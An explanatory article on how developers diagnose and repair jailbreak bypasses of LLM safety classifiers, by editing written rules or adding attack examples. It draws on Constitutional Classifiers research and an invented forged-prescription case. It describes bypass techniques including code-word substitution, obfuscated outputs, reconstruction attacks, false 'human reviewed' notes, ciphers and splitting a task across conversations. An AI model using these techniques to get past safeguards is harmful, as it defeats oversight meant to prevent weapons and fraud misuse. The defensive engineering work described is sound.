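# Revising a safety classifier's written rules or adding attack examples after a bypass

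## What the classifier is trained on and where a repair can enter

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with making chemical weapons. People keep finding ways to word these requests so that the model answers anyway, using techniques called jailbreaks. Many developers therefore add a safeguard classifier, a second model that reads the request, the answer or both, and scores how likely the text is to contain prohibited content. If the score is too high, the user does not get the answer.

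A bypass is an attack that obtains prohibited content without the classifier blocking it. In February 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, invited the public to try to make a guarded version of Claude answer eight questions related to chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the system withstood the attacks for five days. Then four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a technique that worked across the whole set. Anthropic added a new classifier when it brought back its model Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, after a jailbreak had prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that this classifier blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases.

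A developer who learns of a bypass can repair the classifier through its training data in two ways. The developer can edit the written rules that a language model uses to generate training examples, or add the attack and its variants as labeled examples. The effect of each repair depends on the classifier's inputs, outputs and existing training data.

### What the classifier reads and outputs

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic that uses two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the request inside a template that describes the task, then predicts the next words, which amount to "harmful" or "not harmful". The output classifier reads the answer while the guarded model is still writing it. After every token (a word or a piece of a word), it gives a new score that estimates whether the complete answer will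 be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as a score passes the limit.

The older pair of classifiers read requests and answers separately, which left a gap. In one attack that Anthropic describes, the attackers had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the answer looked innocent to anyone who had not seen the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier that closed much of this gap by reading the answer together with the request. Human attackers found 13 serious bypasses of the older pair in 695,000 queries, and 2 of the exchange classifier in 226,000. The exchange classifier's rate is about half as high, but this estimate is rough because it rests on only two bypasses.

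Their final system adds a first stage that uses little compute. This stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that works from the guarded model's internal activations. It scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The final score for that traffic is a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores. Whether one or both classifiers score the traffic, the system compares a single number with a limit.

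### The threshold and what it costs

The classifier gives each text *x* a score *s(x)* and blocks the text when *s(x)* > *t*, where *t* is the threshold. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the prohibited content. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that the classifier blocks.

Lowering *t* also blocks the texts whose scores lie between the new threshold and the old one. Some of these are attacks and some are harmless. The scores of attacks and harmless texts overlap because a chemistry student and a would-be poisoner use much the same vocabulary. No value of *t* can therefore separate the two groups, so blocking more attacks usually means blocking more harmless texts.

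False positives mostly affect harmless users whose work is close to the prohibited subject. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers to block information on chemical weapons and tested them on ordinary chemistry questions. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of those in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of specialist science questions. The same classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's normal traffic, but an average over all traffic can be low even when a small group of users is refused often.

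How broadly a classifier blocks is partly a choice. The same team's first prototype put robustness above everything else and refused about 44% of normal traffic, too much for any commercial service. Anthropic made a milder version of this choice in 2026, when it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at the launch of Fable 5 and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions across all subjects triggered the safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* recounts that the question "What is protein?" triggered them just after launch. Repairs can also increase false positives. Speaking of Fable 5's safeguards against helping rivals to develop frontier models, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers to respond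 to new threats.

The trade-off is strict only while the scores stay the same. Retraining changes the scores, and a better training set can improve both measures. When Sharma and colleagues applied their later training method to the prototype's subject area, the new classifiers let through fewer attacks than the prototype and refused about 1.74% of traffic instead of 44%. The comparison somewhat favors the newer system because the attackers designed those attacks against the prototype, but the choice of attacks is unlikely to explain such a large difference in the refusal rate.

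A lower attack success rate is weak evidence that a repair worked if the false-positive rate has also risen, because the developer could have had the same effect by lowering the threshold. Researchers deal with this by choosing a false-positive rate first. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds so that the classifier refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, and then compared how many attacks got through.

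The attacks in such a comparison also have to be new to the classifier. A held-out test uses attacks, forms, topics or attackers that the developers kept out of training. In one test, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was never in the training data. Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attack attempts that used disguises absent from training. The first test measures how well the classifier handles new attackers, who may well use familiar tricks, while the second measures how well it handles new tricks.

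### Three parts of the training set

The classifier learns its scores from examples, each with the label "harmful" or "harmless". The training set has up to three parts:

*D* = *D*(rules) ∪ *D*(attacks) ∪ *D*(ordinary)

*D*(rules) consists of synthetic examples that a language model generates from the written specification, the natural-language rules on what is prohibited and what is allowed. Anthropic calls this document a constitution; other developers call theirs a policy. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. The specification that Sharma and colleagues published for chemical weapons prohibits help with acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. Its list of allowed topics is far longer and includes the chemistry of baking, wastewater treatment and even crimes unrelated to chemistry, such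 as making a fake ID. A request about fake IDs is therefore labeled "harmless" for this classifier, because the label shows only whether this specification prohibits a text. Other safeguards have to deal with other kinds of harm.

The specification covers both prohibited and allowed content, so *D*(rules) contains examples with both labels. Developers also apply transformations to these examples, such as translation, paraphrase or encoding, which change the form but keep the content.

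*D*(attacks) holds the attack examples, each of which is a found attack, or a variant of one, labeled "harmful". Some come from real incidents or paid testers, and a language model writes the others. In variant generation, known in the literature as jailbreak proliferation, the model writes many attacks in the style of one observed attack. In automated red teaming, it writes new attacks, for instance from descriptions of known techniques.

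A classifier can be trained without examples from automated red teaming, and more attack data improves it only if the labels are right. Sharma and colleagues used automated red teaming for their prototype and found that it helped. They left it out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly harmless texts it produced were too close to the prohibited categories, which made the labels unreliable.

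*D*(ordinary) is a pool of ordinary harmless text, all labeled "harmless". It is there to keep the false-positive rate down. Anthropic had contractors write the queries for its pool instead of using its users' conversations.

The allowed side of the specification improves the classifier even when the pool is large. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the synthetic harmless examples, keeping the pool in both cases. Those trained with the examples were over 40% more robust to attacks, probably because the everyday questions in the pool rarely come near the prohibited subject, so the classifier learns little from them about where the boundary is.

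After editing the written rules, the developer regenerates the synthetic data, which changes *D*(rules), and retrains the classifier. Adding the attack and its variants changes *D*(attacks). Neither repair requires changing the pool, but both change the scores, so the developer has to set the threshold again.

### Where the two approaches come from

The idea of learning from a few observed attacks comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, New York University and the research programme MATS. Attackers had publicly broken even strong defenses within hours of release, and a decade of work on the similar problem in image recognition had brought little progress. Peng and colleagues therefore proposed that developers watch for new attacks and adapt quickly after seeing a handful, instead of counting on a defense that withstands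 everything. Of the five methods they compared, fine-tuning an input classifier on the observed attacks, generated variants and harmless queries was the most effective. The approach works only if someone notices the attack, and they assumed that the developer can recognize a harmful answer after the fact, even if not in time to stop it.

*Constitutional Classifiers*, which followed in January 2025, describes training a classifier from written rules. With this method, the developer tries to cover the prohibited subject before any attack arrives. The developer can also make repairs by rewriting the rules when a new threat appears, which Anthropic presented as a way to adapt rapidly to novel attacks.

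The two papers share three authors, Alwin Peng, Ethan Perez and Mrinank Sharma, and do not represent rival schools. The second paper concludes that a responsible deployment will need complementary defenses, including rapid response, and its prototype already combined synthetic examples from rules with generated attacks. A developer with a working classifier faces the choice between revising the rules and adding attack examples each time a bypass is found.

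### An example: forged prescriptions

In an invented case, an online health service runs a chatbot with a safeguard classifier that blocks requests for help with forging medical prescriptions. The written specification prohibits help with producing a false prescription, imitating a doctor's signature or getting a pharmacy to accept a prescription that no doctor wrote. It allows explanations of the abbreviations on a prescription and advice on asking a doctor for a larger supply or dealing with a lost prescription. The classifier reads the request and the answer together. The service discovers two bypasses in one week.

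In bypass A, a user asks in plain words how to alter the quantity on a genuine prescription. No rule mentions this, because the people who wrote the rules had not thought of it. In the training set, the examples labeled "harmful" concern false prescriptions, while questions about genuine ones are labeled "harmless". The request resembles the harmless examples, so its score stays below the threshold. It still counts as a bypass because the service was never meant to give such help.

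In bypass B, a user first agrees on code words with the chatbot, such as "greeting card" for a prescription. The user then asks in code for help forging a prescription, which the first rule clearly prohibits, and the chatbot answers in the same code. The classifier received both sides of the conversation, including the message that set up the code, but its score was low because none of its training examples disguised this request in this way.

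The two bypasses differ in content, which is what an attack asks for, and in form, which is how the request or the answer is disguised. Bypass A has new content in an ordinary form, so the obvious repair is to edit the rules to prohibit altering genuine prescriptions. Bypass B has familiar content in a new form, so the obvious repair is to add the conversation to the attack examples, along with variants that use other code words.

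The service could also swap these repairs. It could add the text of bypass A to the attack examples and leave the rules unchanged. For bypass B, it could write a rule about form, as Sharma and colleagues did. Their classifiers flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, regardless of what the message contains. Such a rule would have caught bypass B, but it would also block a parent who wants help inventing a secret language for a child's birthday party.

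## Finding out why the attack got through

The repairs for bypasses A and B look obvious because the example states what went wrong. After a real bypass, the developer has only a transcript and a score that stayed too low, and has to find the cause. There are five possibilities:

- The written specification does not cover the content.
- The specification covers the content, but the generated training data contains too few examples of it.
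- The training data contains no examples of the form.
- The classifier does not receive the information it needs to recognize the attack.
- The software around the classifier fails.

Editing the rules suits the first cause. For the second, the developer can leave the rules alone and generate more examples from them. Adding attack examples suits the third. Neither rule edits nor attack examples fix the last two causes.

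OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a dozen reports from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Some reports led OpenAI to fix its product software, some to fix how it enforced its policies, and some to train its classifiers further.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two attacks that led to different fixes. Testers from US CAISI and UK AISI got past an early classifier by adding false notes, for instance that a human had already reviewed the text, and Anthropic patched that weakness. The testers also found a way to encode whole harmful conversations. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response, because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

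### Faults outside the classifier

The quickest test is to look up the classifier's score in the logs. If the score was above the threshold and the user still received the text, the classifier flagged the text correctly and the surrounding software failed. If the logs contain no score, the text probably never reached the classifier. New training data would not fix either problem. The logs for bypasses A and B show scores below the threshold, so the developer has to investigate further.

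Anthropic ran a bug bounty on the prototype that Sharma and colleagues built, offering participants up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to almost any prohibited question in a subject area. One report seemed to describe such a technique. The team investigated and found that an implementation error had let participants receive up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Because the classifier had correctly identified the answer as harmful, neither editing a rule nor adding an attack example would have helped.

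Cunningham and colleagues also found infrastructure bugs that worked as jailbreaks, and recommend testing the system end to end. OpenAI fixed configuration faults that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation.

Users can also receive harmful text when the software works but the classifier's score passes the threshold too late. Sharma and colleagues checked for this in a test with about 10,000 attack attempts. For each answer that the output classifier stopped, they kept only the text up to the point where the score first passed the threshold. In 117 cases, that text was already harmful. This is a fault in the classifier, and the developer can find it by checking what text the user had received by the time of the block.

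### Removing the disguise

If the score was too low, the developer rewrites the attack in plain words and submits it again. If the plain version scores above the threshold, the classifier recognizes the content but misses it in the attack's form. If the plain version also scores at or below the threshold, the classifier misses the content even without a disguise.

For bypass B, the developer deletes the message that set up the code and replaces "greeting card" with "prescription" throughout the conversation. The classifier blocks the result, so the problem is the form. Bypass A was already in plain words, so its low score shows that the problem is the content.

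Some attacks use several disguises, and the developer should remove them one at a time. In one attack that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the user scatters the pieces of a request through a computer program and tells the model to answer in altered spelling. The scattering gets the request past the input classifier, and the spelling gets the answer past the output classifier. Removing both at once would show that the disguises matter, but not which classifier each one defeats.

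The test is valid only if the plain version asks for the same thing as the attack. In the bug bounty, many of the highest-scoring reports came from participants who had reworded a prohibited question until it was nearly harmless. Sharma and colleagues later ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts on a model without safety training. Only about 16% of its answers counted as successful attacks, probably because many of the prompts no longer asked the original question. If a developer labels such prompts "harmful" and adds them to the training data, the classifier learns to block ordinary questions.

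Sharma and colleagues used a check in their automated tests that also works here. They gave the disguised and plain versions of a prompt to a model without safeguards and compared the two answers. If the answers had too little in common, they discarded the disguised version because its meaning had changed.

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested safeguard classifiers on 990 plain requests and more than 5,000 disguised ones. LLM Guard, an open-source tool, caught some elaborate jailbreaks but detected 0% of the plain harmful requests in nine of eleven subject areas and about 3% in the other two. It also failed on simple encodings. A classifier like this has learned to recognize certain disguises, and more attack examples could help it catch more jailbreaks while plain harmful requests still get through.

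The best classifiers have improved since then. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems, including specialized classifiers and general-purpose language models asked to act as classifiers. It tested the same requests in plain and disguised form, using 720 plain prompts and 6,406 disguised versions of them. The best specialized classifiers detected 93–96% of plain harmful content, about as much as the best general-purpose models. On disguised requests, the general-purpose models had the higher median detection rate in three of four datasets.

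This suggests that a good specialized classifier is now more likely to fail on a request in an unfamiliar form than on a plainly worded one. However, the plain requests in *BELLS-O* are all clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Gaps in a specification are more likely to involve borderline requests, which the benchmark leaves out.

### Comparing the plain request with the rules and the data

When the plain version gets through, the developer has to find out whether a rule or a set of examples is missing. To test this, the developer gives a careful reader only the written specification and the plain request, and asks them to label the request. The people who wrote the rules are poor readers for this test because they know what they meant and will fill in the gaps without noticing.

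A language model can also act as the reader, but it has learned a standard of harm that may differ from the written rules. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers performed worse when they started from a model with safety training. They suggest that such a model may, for example, treat all talk of explosives as harmful, even though their specification covers only chemical weapons. The developer should therefore ask the reader, human or model, to name the rule behind each label.

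For bypass A, the reader looks for a rule against altering the quantity on a genuine prescription. The specification prohibits producing a false prescription, but readers could disagree about whether a prescription written by a doctor becomes false when only the quantity is changed. The language model that generates the training data works from the same words, so this disagreement is a sign of a gap in the specification, and the first cause applies.

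If every reader had instead called the request prohibited under the existing rule, the second cause would be more likely. "Producing a false prescription" covers many acts, and a language model can write hundreds of examples about inventing a prescription from nothing without writing one about changing a number. Refusals can leave further gaps in the data. Even models trained to comply with every request sometimes refuse to write harmful examples. Sharma and colleagues filter out these refusals, which is necessary but may leave few examples on the subjects the model refused most often.

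The developer can check for this by looking up the training examples nearest to the plain request. One method uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists *u* and *v*, the usual measure is

similarity(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The developer sorts the training examples by this number and reads the first few dozen with their labels. If even the nearest ones are about something else, the data has a hole. For bypass A, the search turns up the harmless questions about genuine prescriptions.

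Searching the training data by meaning reveals little about whether it included an attack's form. The nearest neighbors of the coded version of bypass B are harmless chats about greeting cards, while those of the plain version are correctly labeled forgery requests. To find out whether the form was included, the developer has to check which transformations were used in the training data. For bypass B, none of them replaced words with an agreed code, so the third cause applies.

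If the search finds plenty of similar examples, all correctly labeled, the classifier may be too small to learn the distinction. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data and found that the larger ones were consistently more robust.

### Checking what the classifier receives

To check for the fourth cause, the developer shows a reader exactly the text that the classifier received, then the whole exchange. If the reader changes the label from "harmless" to "harmful", the classifier lacked information. The classifier had enough information in bypass B, because a reader with the same text can tell that the user is asking for a forgery.

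The result would be different if the service used a separate output classifier that read only the answers. That classifier would receive advice on making a greeting card and label it "harmless". Adding attack examples would be a poor fix, because an output classifier gives an answer *a* the same score *s(a)* whether it follows an innocent question *q*₁ or a coded question *q*₂. Training can at most bring *s(a)* close to the share of exchanges with this answer that are harmful, so adding the attack to the training data raises the score for everyone who asks about greeting cards. A classifier that reads both the question and the answer can give *s(q*₁*, a)* and *s(q*₂*, a)* different values.

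Cunningham and colleagues faced this problem with Anthropic's older pair of classifiers. Two kinds of attack got past them. Reconstruction attacks split a request into harmless-looking pieces within a longer text and have the model put them back together. Output obfuscation attacks disguise the answer, as in the "food flavorings" attack.

Such disguises also make the guarded model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the team because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that weaken the model less.

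The main repair was the exchange classifier, which first scores the request alone and then rescores the whole exchange as the model writes. This also helps against reconstruction attacks. The pieces of such an attack are hard to recognize while scattered through the request, but once the model starts to assemble them, the result often looks like the ciphers the input classifier had already learned to block. The team found that the existing input classifier worked well in the new role, so they used it without special training.

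The team then had people try to get both systems to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of the eight in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
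| Model that reads the answers | A smaller internal model | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Attackers' queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4, after 27 hours of work on average | 1, after 100 hours of work |
| Share of normal traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 |

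Anthropic said the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, but the counts are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of all the queries, so if the two systems were equally easy to break, it would account for two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about one time in four. A later system that also read both sides of the exchange had 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the exchange classifier. This makes chance a less likely explanation, although the team had by then changed the classifiers and half of the questions.

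The two systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues do not think this affected the comparison much, because earlier tests had shown that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. A bigger problem is that the exchange classifier is larger than the output classifier it replaced. Larger classifiers are generally more robust, so some of the improvement may come from size rather than from reading both sides, and the comparison cannot separate the two. A stricter threshold probably does not explain the improvement, because the team set both systems to the same refusal rate on WildChat and the exchange classifier refused less of Anthropic's normal traffic.

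The larger model also caused the 50% increase in computing cost. The team soon cut computing cost by a factor of 5.4 through a cheaper first stage, newer models and other savings.

An exchange classifier still reads only one conversation at a time. Some participants in the earlier bug bounty broke a harmful task into parts that each looked innocent. If an attacker asks for each part in a separate conversation, a careful reader would label each conversation "harmless", and so would a well-trained classifier. The developer would have to compare conversations to catch such an attack.

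## Editing the rules and regenerating the training data

When the tests show a gap in the written specification, as they do for bypass A, the developer edits the rules and regenerates *D*(rules). The edit may be one sentence long, but the classifier normally learns it only through examples that a language model generates from the edited rules, so the repair depends on every step between the rule and the trained classifier.

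### From a written rule to a trained classifier

Sharma and colleagues write their rules as lists of prohibited categories, such as "purifying restricted chemicals", and allowed categories, such as "explaining high-school chemistry". The developer edits the rules by changing an entry in one of these lists. A language model then writes requests that fall under each category. It has to be a helpful-only model, one without refusal training, because an ordinary assistant would decline to write many of the prohibited requests. The same model writes both harmful and harmless answers to each request, so that the output classifier is trained on both.

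Another model then filters out refusals and off-topic text. A refusal left in the data with the label "harmful" teaches the classifier something false, and non-English refusals are easy to miss. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report by Astroware AI, describes an openly available input classifier trained on data from a written constitution. The company found a Swahili refusal that had passed an English keyword filter and entered the data as a harmless example. It now uses an embedding model to compare each translated text with 16 standard refusals. Refusals have a similarity of 0.85 to 0.95 and genuine content 0.40 to 0.61, so the filter drops everything above 0.72.

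Sharma and colleagues then transform the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, varying the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), applying known jailbreak techniques and combining several of these changes. They found that using more transformations generally made the classifier more robust, as did more training data.

The developer has to transform both harmful and harmless examples. For an early version of HaloGuard, its developer translated only the harmful ones. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. Translating harmless examples as well reduced the problem, but the smaller of the two released models still flagged about two-thirds of harmless prompts in the Indian and Southeast Asian languages tested.

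The developer then adds the pool of ordinary harmless text and trains the classifier. An output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete, so its training applies the label of the whole answer to every beginning of that answer. For an answer of *T* tokens with the label *y* (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), Sharma and colleagues minimize

*L* = *λL*₀ + Σₖ BCE(*y*, *p*ₖ), summed over *k* = 1, …, *T*

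where *p*ₖ is the probability of harm that the classifier predicts after *k* tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as *p*ₖ moves away from *y*. *L*₀ measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text, and *λ* sets how much that counts.

If a rule edit adds a category in which many harmful answers open with the same phrase, and no harmless answers do, the classifier learns to stop any answer that opens this way. Adding harmless examples with the same opening helps only partly. Cunningham and colleagues note that when a harmful and a harmless answer share a harmless opening, a loss of this kind pushes the score for the opening toward 0.5. They weighted the loss differently for their linear probe, so that the probe can rate an answer as harmless until the harmful part begins.

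Finally, the developer resets the threshold, because a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing with the new classifier. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that blocked the most attacks within three limits. Compared with the unguarded model, the system could refuse at most 0.5 percentage points more of the longer WildChat conversations and 5 points more of the requests in OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. It could also wrongly refuse at most 5% of single WildChat requests.

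### The edit that closes bypass A

To cover bypass A, the health service could add this prohibited category:

- Help with changing a genuine prescription after the prescriber has issued it, for example its quantity, strength, date or number of refills.

With this category alone, the language model would write many harmful examples about quantities on genuine prescriptions. The classifier could then learn to block the subject altogether, including questions from patients who think the doctor made a mistake. The service therefore adds a neighboring allowed category:

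- Understanding the details on a genuine prescription, reporting an error in it, and asking the prescriber or pharmacist to correct it.

The training data now includes a patient who wants to change the 30 on a prescription to a 60, and another who was promised 60 tablets, received a prescription for 30 and wants to know whom to call. Both requests mention the same numbers and the same document, so the classifier has to learn to distinguish them by what the patient wants to do.

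The HaloGuard pipeline enforces this pairing. Each prohibited subcategory has a list of words it shares with legitimate uses and a list of the closest harmless subjects, which for arson include fire investigation and teaching fire science. The language model writes each harmful request together with a harmless one that has the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. If a prohibited subcategory has no harmless counterpart, the software reports an error and the developer has to supply one. Of the 1.26 million examples in the final dataset, 48% are harmless texts close to a prohibited subject, 35% are harmful and 17% are general harmless texts. The company credits the pairing for much of the classifier's accuracy, but its benchmarks compare whole systems, so they do not show how much the pairing contributed.

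The service's old data may also include examples of a user altering a genuine prescription that are labeled "harmless", which was correct under the old rules. If the service simply adds new examples, the classifier trains on contradictory labels. Regenerating all of *D*(rules) avoids this, but the service also has to check the harmless pool, because everything in it is labeled "harmless" whatever the current rules are.

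After training, the service submits bypass A again in several wordings and measures false positives on ordinary questions about prescriptions. An average over all traffic would hide most of an increase in false positives on one topic. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers blocked 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry conversations, on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. That is about nine times the increase in refusals across Claude's normal traffic.

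### Other kinds of edit

Adding a prohibited category changes some labels from "harmless" to "harmful", and a few words in the rule can determine how many. The published chemical-weapons specification prohibits help with producing Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its rule on evading export controls and supplier checks also covers Schedule 2. Adding "or Schedule 2" to the production rule would extend it to chemicals that have ordinary industrial uses.

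Narrowing a prohibited category changes some labels from harmful to harmless. The health service prohibits helping someone get a pharmacy to accept a prescription that no doctor wrote. In many places nurses and pharmacists can also write prescriptions, so the rule covers their patients too. The service can replace "no doctor" with "no authorized prescriber". This removes false positives, but attackers can now use the excuse that a nurse wrote a forged prescription. The service needs harmful training examples that include this claim, or the classifier may learn to allow any request that mentions a nurse.

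Adding an allowed category often changes no labels. For example, advice on reporting a prescription error was already harmless under the old rules. With the new category, the language model writes examples of such requests, and training on them lowers the classifier's scores for those requests. This is useful when a classifier blocks a subject that its rules never prohibited.

The allowed list in the chemical-weapons specification includes making a sandwich and explaining string theory, along with "accessing a college laboratory", "purification of natural gas" and "developing release systems for a computer program". The last three reuse vocabulary from the prohibited list, which covers access to chemical laboratories, the purification of chemical agents and release systems for weapons. Like HaloGuard's harmless twins, they probably serve to teach the classifier that words like "purification"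 and "release" do not make a request harmful.

### A rule about form

The developer can also write a rule about how people communicate. For example, Sharma and colleagues have a rule against teaching the model a cipher, whatever the content. The rule is not in the published lists of categories, but the classifier reads it in the template placed around each request. The team also trained the classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication.

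Under the rule, the classifier checks whether a user is setting up a code, which is much easier than judging a coded message by its content. Judging the content requires decoding the message, and an attacker can always invent another code. Under the template, the classifier should also flag completely unintelligible text so that the team can investigate it. It should watch for obvious substitutions, such as a cake recipe in which the cake is plainly a weapon, but let an ordinary cake recipe pass.

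The rule can also block harmless users. The parent inventing a secret language, a teacher preparing a cipher puzzle and a student with cryptography homework all do what it prohibits. The classifier may let some of these requests through, but when it blocks one, it is applying the rule as written.

The usual measurements can miss these refusals of harmless requests. If the developer labels a test set by the same specification, the cipher puzzle counts as harmful and blocking it counts as a success. Detecting the problem requires measuring refusals in real traffic or labeling the requests by a different standard. Sharma and colleagues measured refusals in real traffic but did not report how many came from the cipher rule. A developer may accept such refusals to guard against chemical weapons, where one missed answer could do enormous harm. The rule would also be acceptable for a chatbot that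 mostly answers questions about prescriptions, because few of its users need ciphers. It would be harder to justify for a general assistant that guards against forged prescriptions.

Such a rule does not stop every code either. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, the most successful techniques included using ciphers and encodings that got past the output classifier and replacing the name of a dangerous chemical with an innocent word. Anthropic does not say whether the classifiers in the challenge had the exact instruction from the paper.

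### How allowed categories make the classifier more robust

The best evidence on what the rules contribute comes from experiments in which Sharma and colleagues removed part of the training data. One of these experiments showed that synthetic harmless examples improved robustness by over 40%. The team attributes the gain to these examples helping the classifier recognize the harmless queries used to set the threshold.

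As a hypothetical example, suppose many harmless chemistry questions score up to 0.7. The developer has to set the threshold near 0.7 to keep false positives within the limit, so attacks that score 0.5 or 0.6 get through. If training on allowed chemistry brings the harmless scores down to 0.3, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.3. The classifier then blocks those attacks, even though their scores have not changed.

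In a second experiment, the team divided the allowed categories into three groups and removed one at a time:

- harmless chemistry, such as the chemistry of baking
- harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as hacking and counterfeit money
- harmless subjects outside chemistry, such as gardening advice

Removing any of the groups clearly made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. No single group mattered most for both classifiers. The result for harmful subjects outside chemistry is easy to explain, because without them little in the training data teaches the classifier to distinguish chemical weapons from harm in general. The result for everyday subjects is more surprising, since the harmless pool already covers everyday requests. The entries that use words from the prohibited list may account for part of the effect, but the team did not test this.

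The developer can also expand the allowed list by running the classifier on harmless text, sorting the texts it wrongly blocks by subject, adding those subjects as allowed categories and retraining. Sharma and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that repeating this process reduced false positives, but they give no figures.

These experiments show that the part of a specification that describes allowed content matters a great deal. They provide less evidence about how to repair a single bypass, because each experiment removed a whole group of categories rather than changing one entry.

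Sharma and colleagues write that they could adapt their classifiers quickly, "without manual data collection", when they noticed weaknesses during development. This is plausible, since a language model writes the new examples. However, the paper does not report how long these repairs took, and neither its main text nor its appendices on the specification and the training give a before-and-after measurement of a single edit. The team recommends updating the specification regularly to address weaknesses found in testing, but notes that not all of its practical advice is supported by controlled experiments.

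The large improvement from the prototype to the later classifiers cannot fill this gap because the team made several changes between the two. They wrote a new specification, added an explicit list of allowed categories, chose better training settings, used more data and applied more transformations. Any of these could have produced much of the gain. Later work has not isolated the effect either. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future research use targeted synthetic data to teach the classifier the intended boundary. *HaloGuard 1.0* also leaves a measured comparison of successive versions to future work.

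### How a rule edit fails

#### The generator leaves out what it does not think of

*Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) describes data generation as drawing a dataset *D* from a distribution *p*(*D* | *P*; *G*), where *P* is the policy and *G* is the language model that writes the examples. Editing the rules changes *P* but does not change *G* or the patterns it tends to produce.

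If *G* writes a certain kind of request with probability *q*, the chance that *n* independent examples include none of that kind is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For *q* = 1/10,000 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 90%. The developer would need about 30,000 examples to reduce it to 5%. Naming the missing kind of request in the rules takes much less work, provided that someone has thought of it.

Developers also try to spread the examples systematically. The *HaloGuard 1.0* pipeline sorts the requests in each subcategory into a grid by framing (direct, hypothetical or role-play), content requested (an overview, steps or technical detail) and format (prose, a list or questions and answers). The software can then count the examples in each cell and generate more where there are few. *BARRED* (2026), which describes a method for training small classifiers on custom policies, also splits each policy into several dimensions.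 Tests that removed parts of the method showed that this step was essential for good training data.

A grid covers only the dimensions its designers chose. The people who wrote the prescription rules did not think of altering a genuine prescription, and a grid built on "producing a false prescription" could easily have missed it too.

Synthetic requests also tend to be too tidy, with complete sentences and an openly stated purpose. A classifier trained on them may do worse on the fragments that real users type. Astroware therefore gives the language model real prompts and has it imitate their length, tone and vocabulary.

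#### Vague rules give unreliable labels

Suppose the service had prohibited "suspicious changes to a prescription". The language model would have to decide which changes are suspicious and might label nearly identical requests differently. If 60% of those requests are labeled "harmful", a well-trained classifier gives them all a score of about 0.6. The classifier then lets them all through if the threshold is 0.8 and blocks them all, including the harmless ones, if the threshold is 0.5.

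*Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which presents software for turning policies into training data, warns that a language model asked simply for "unsafe" examples follows its own safety training instead of the target policy. Such a request also often produces harmless texts, and training on them leads to too many refusals.

The generator can look for these errors by checking its own labels and then clarify the policy, as in *Unified Multi-Task Learning*. This should catch careless mistakes, but a model that misread a rule once may well misread it again. *BARRED* has models debate each label, and this step also proved essential in its tests.

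The corrections also help find bad rules. Astroware logs the examples that its checking model rejected or rewrote, because deleting the bad ones would hide what caused them. If examples meant to be harmless keep turning into harmful instructions in one category, the company takes this as a sign that the rule or the generation prompt is wrong.

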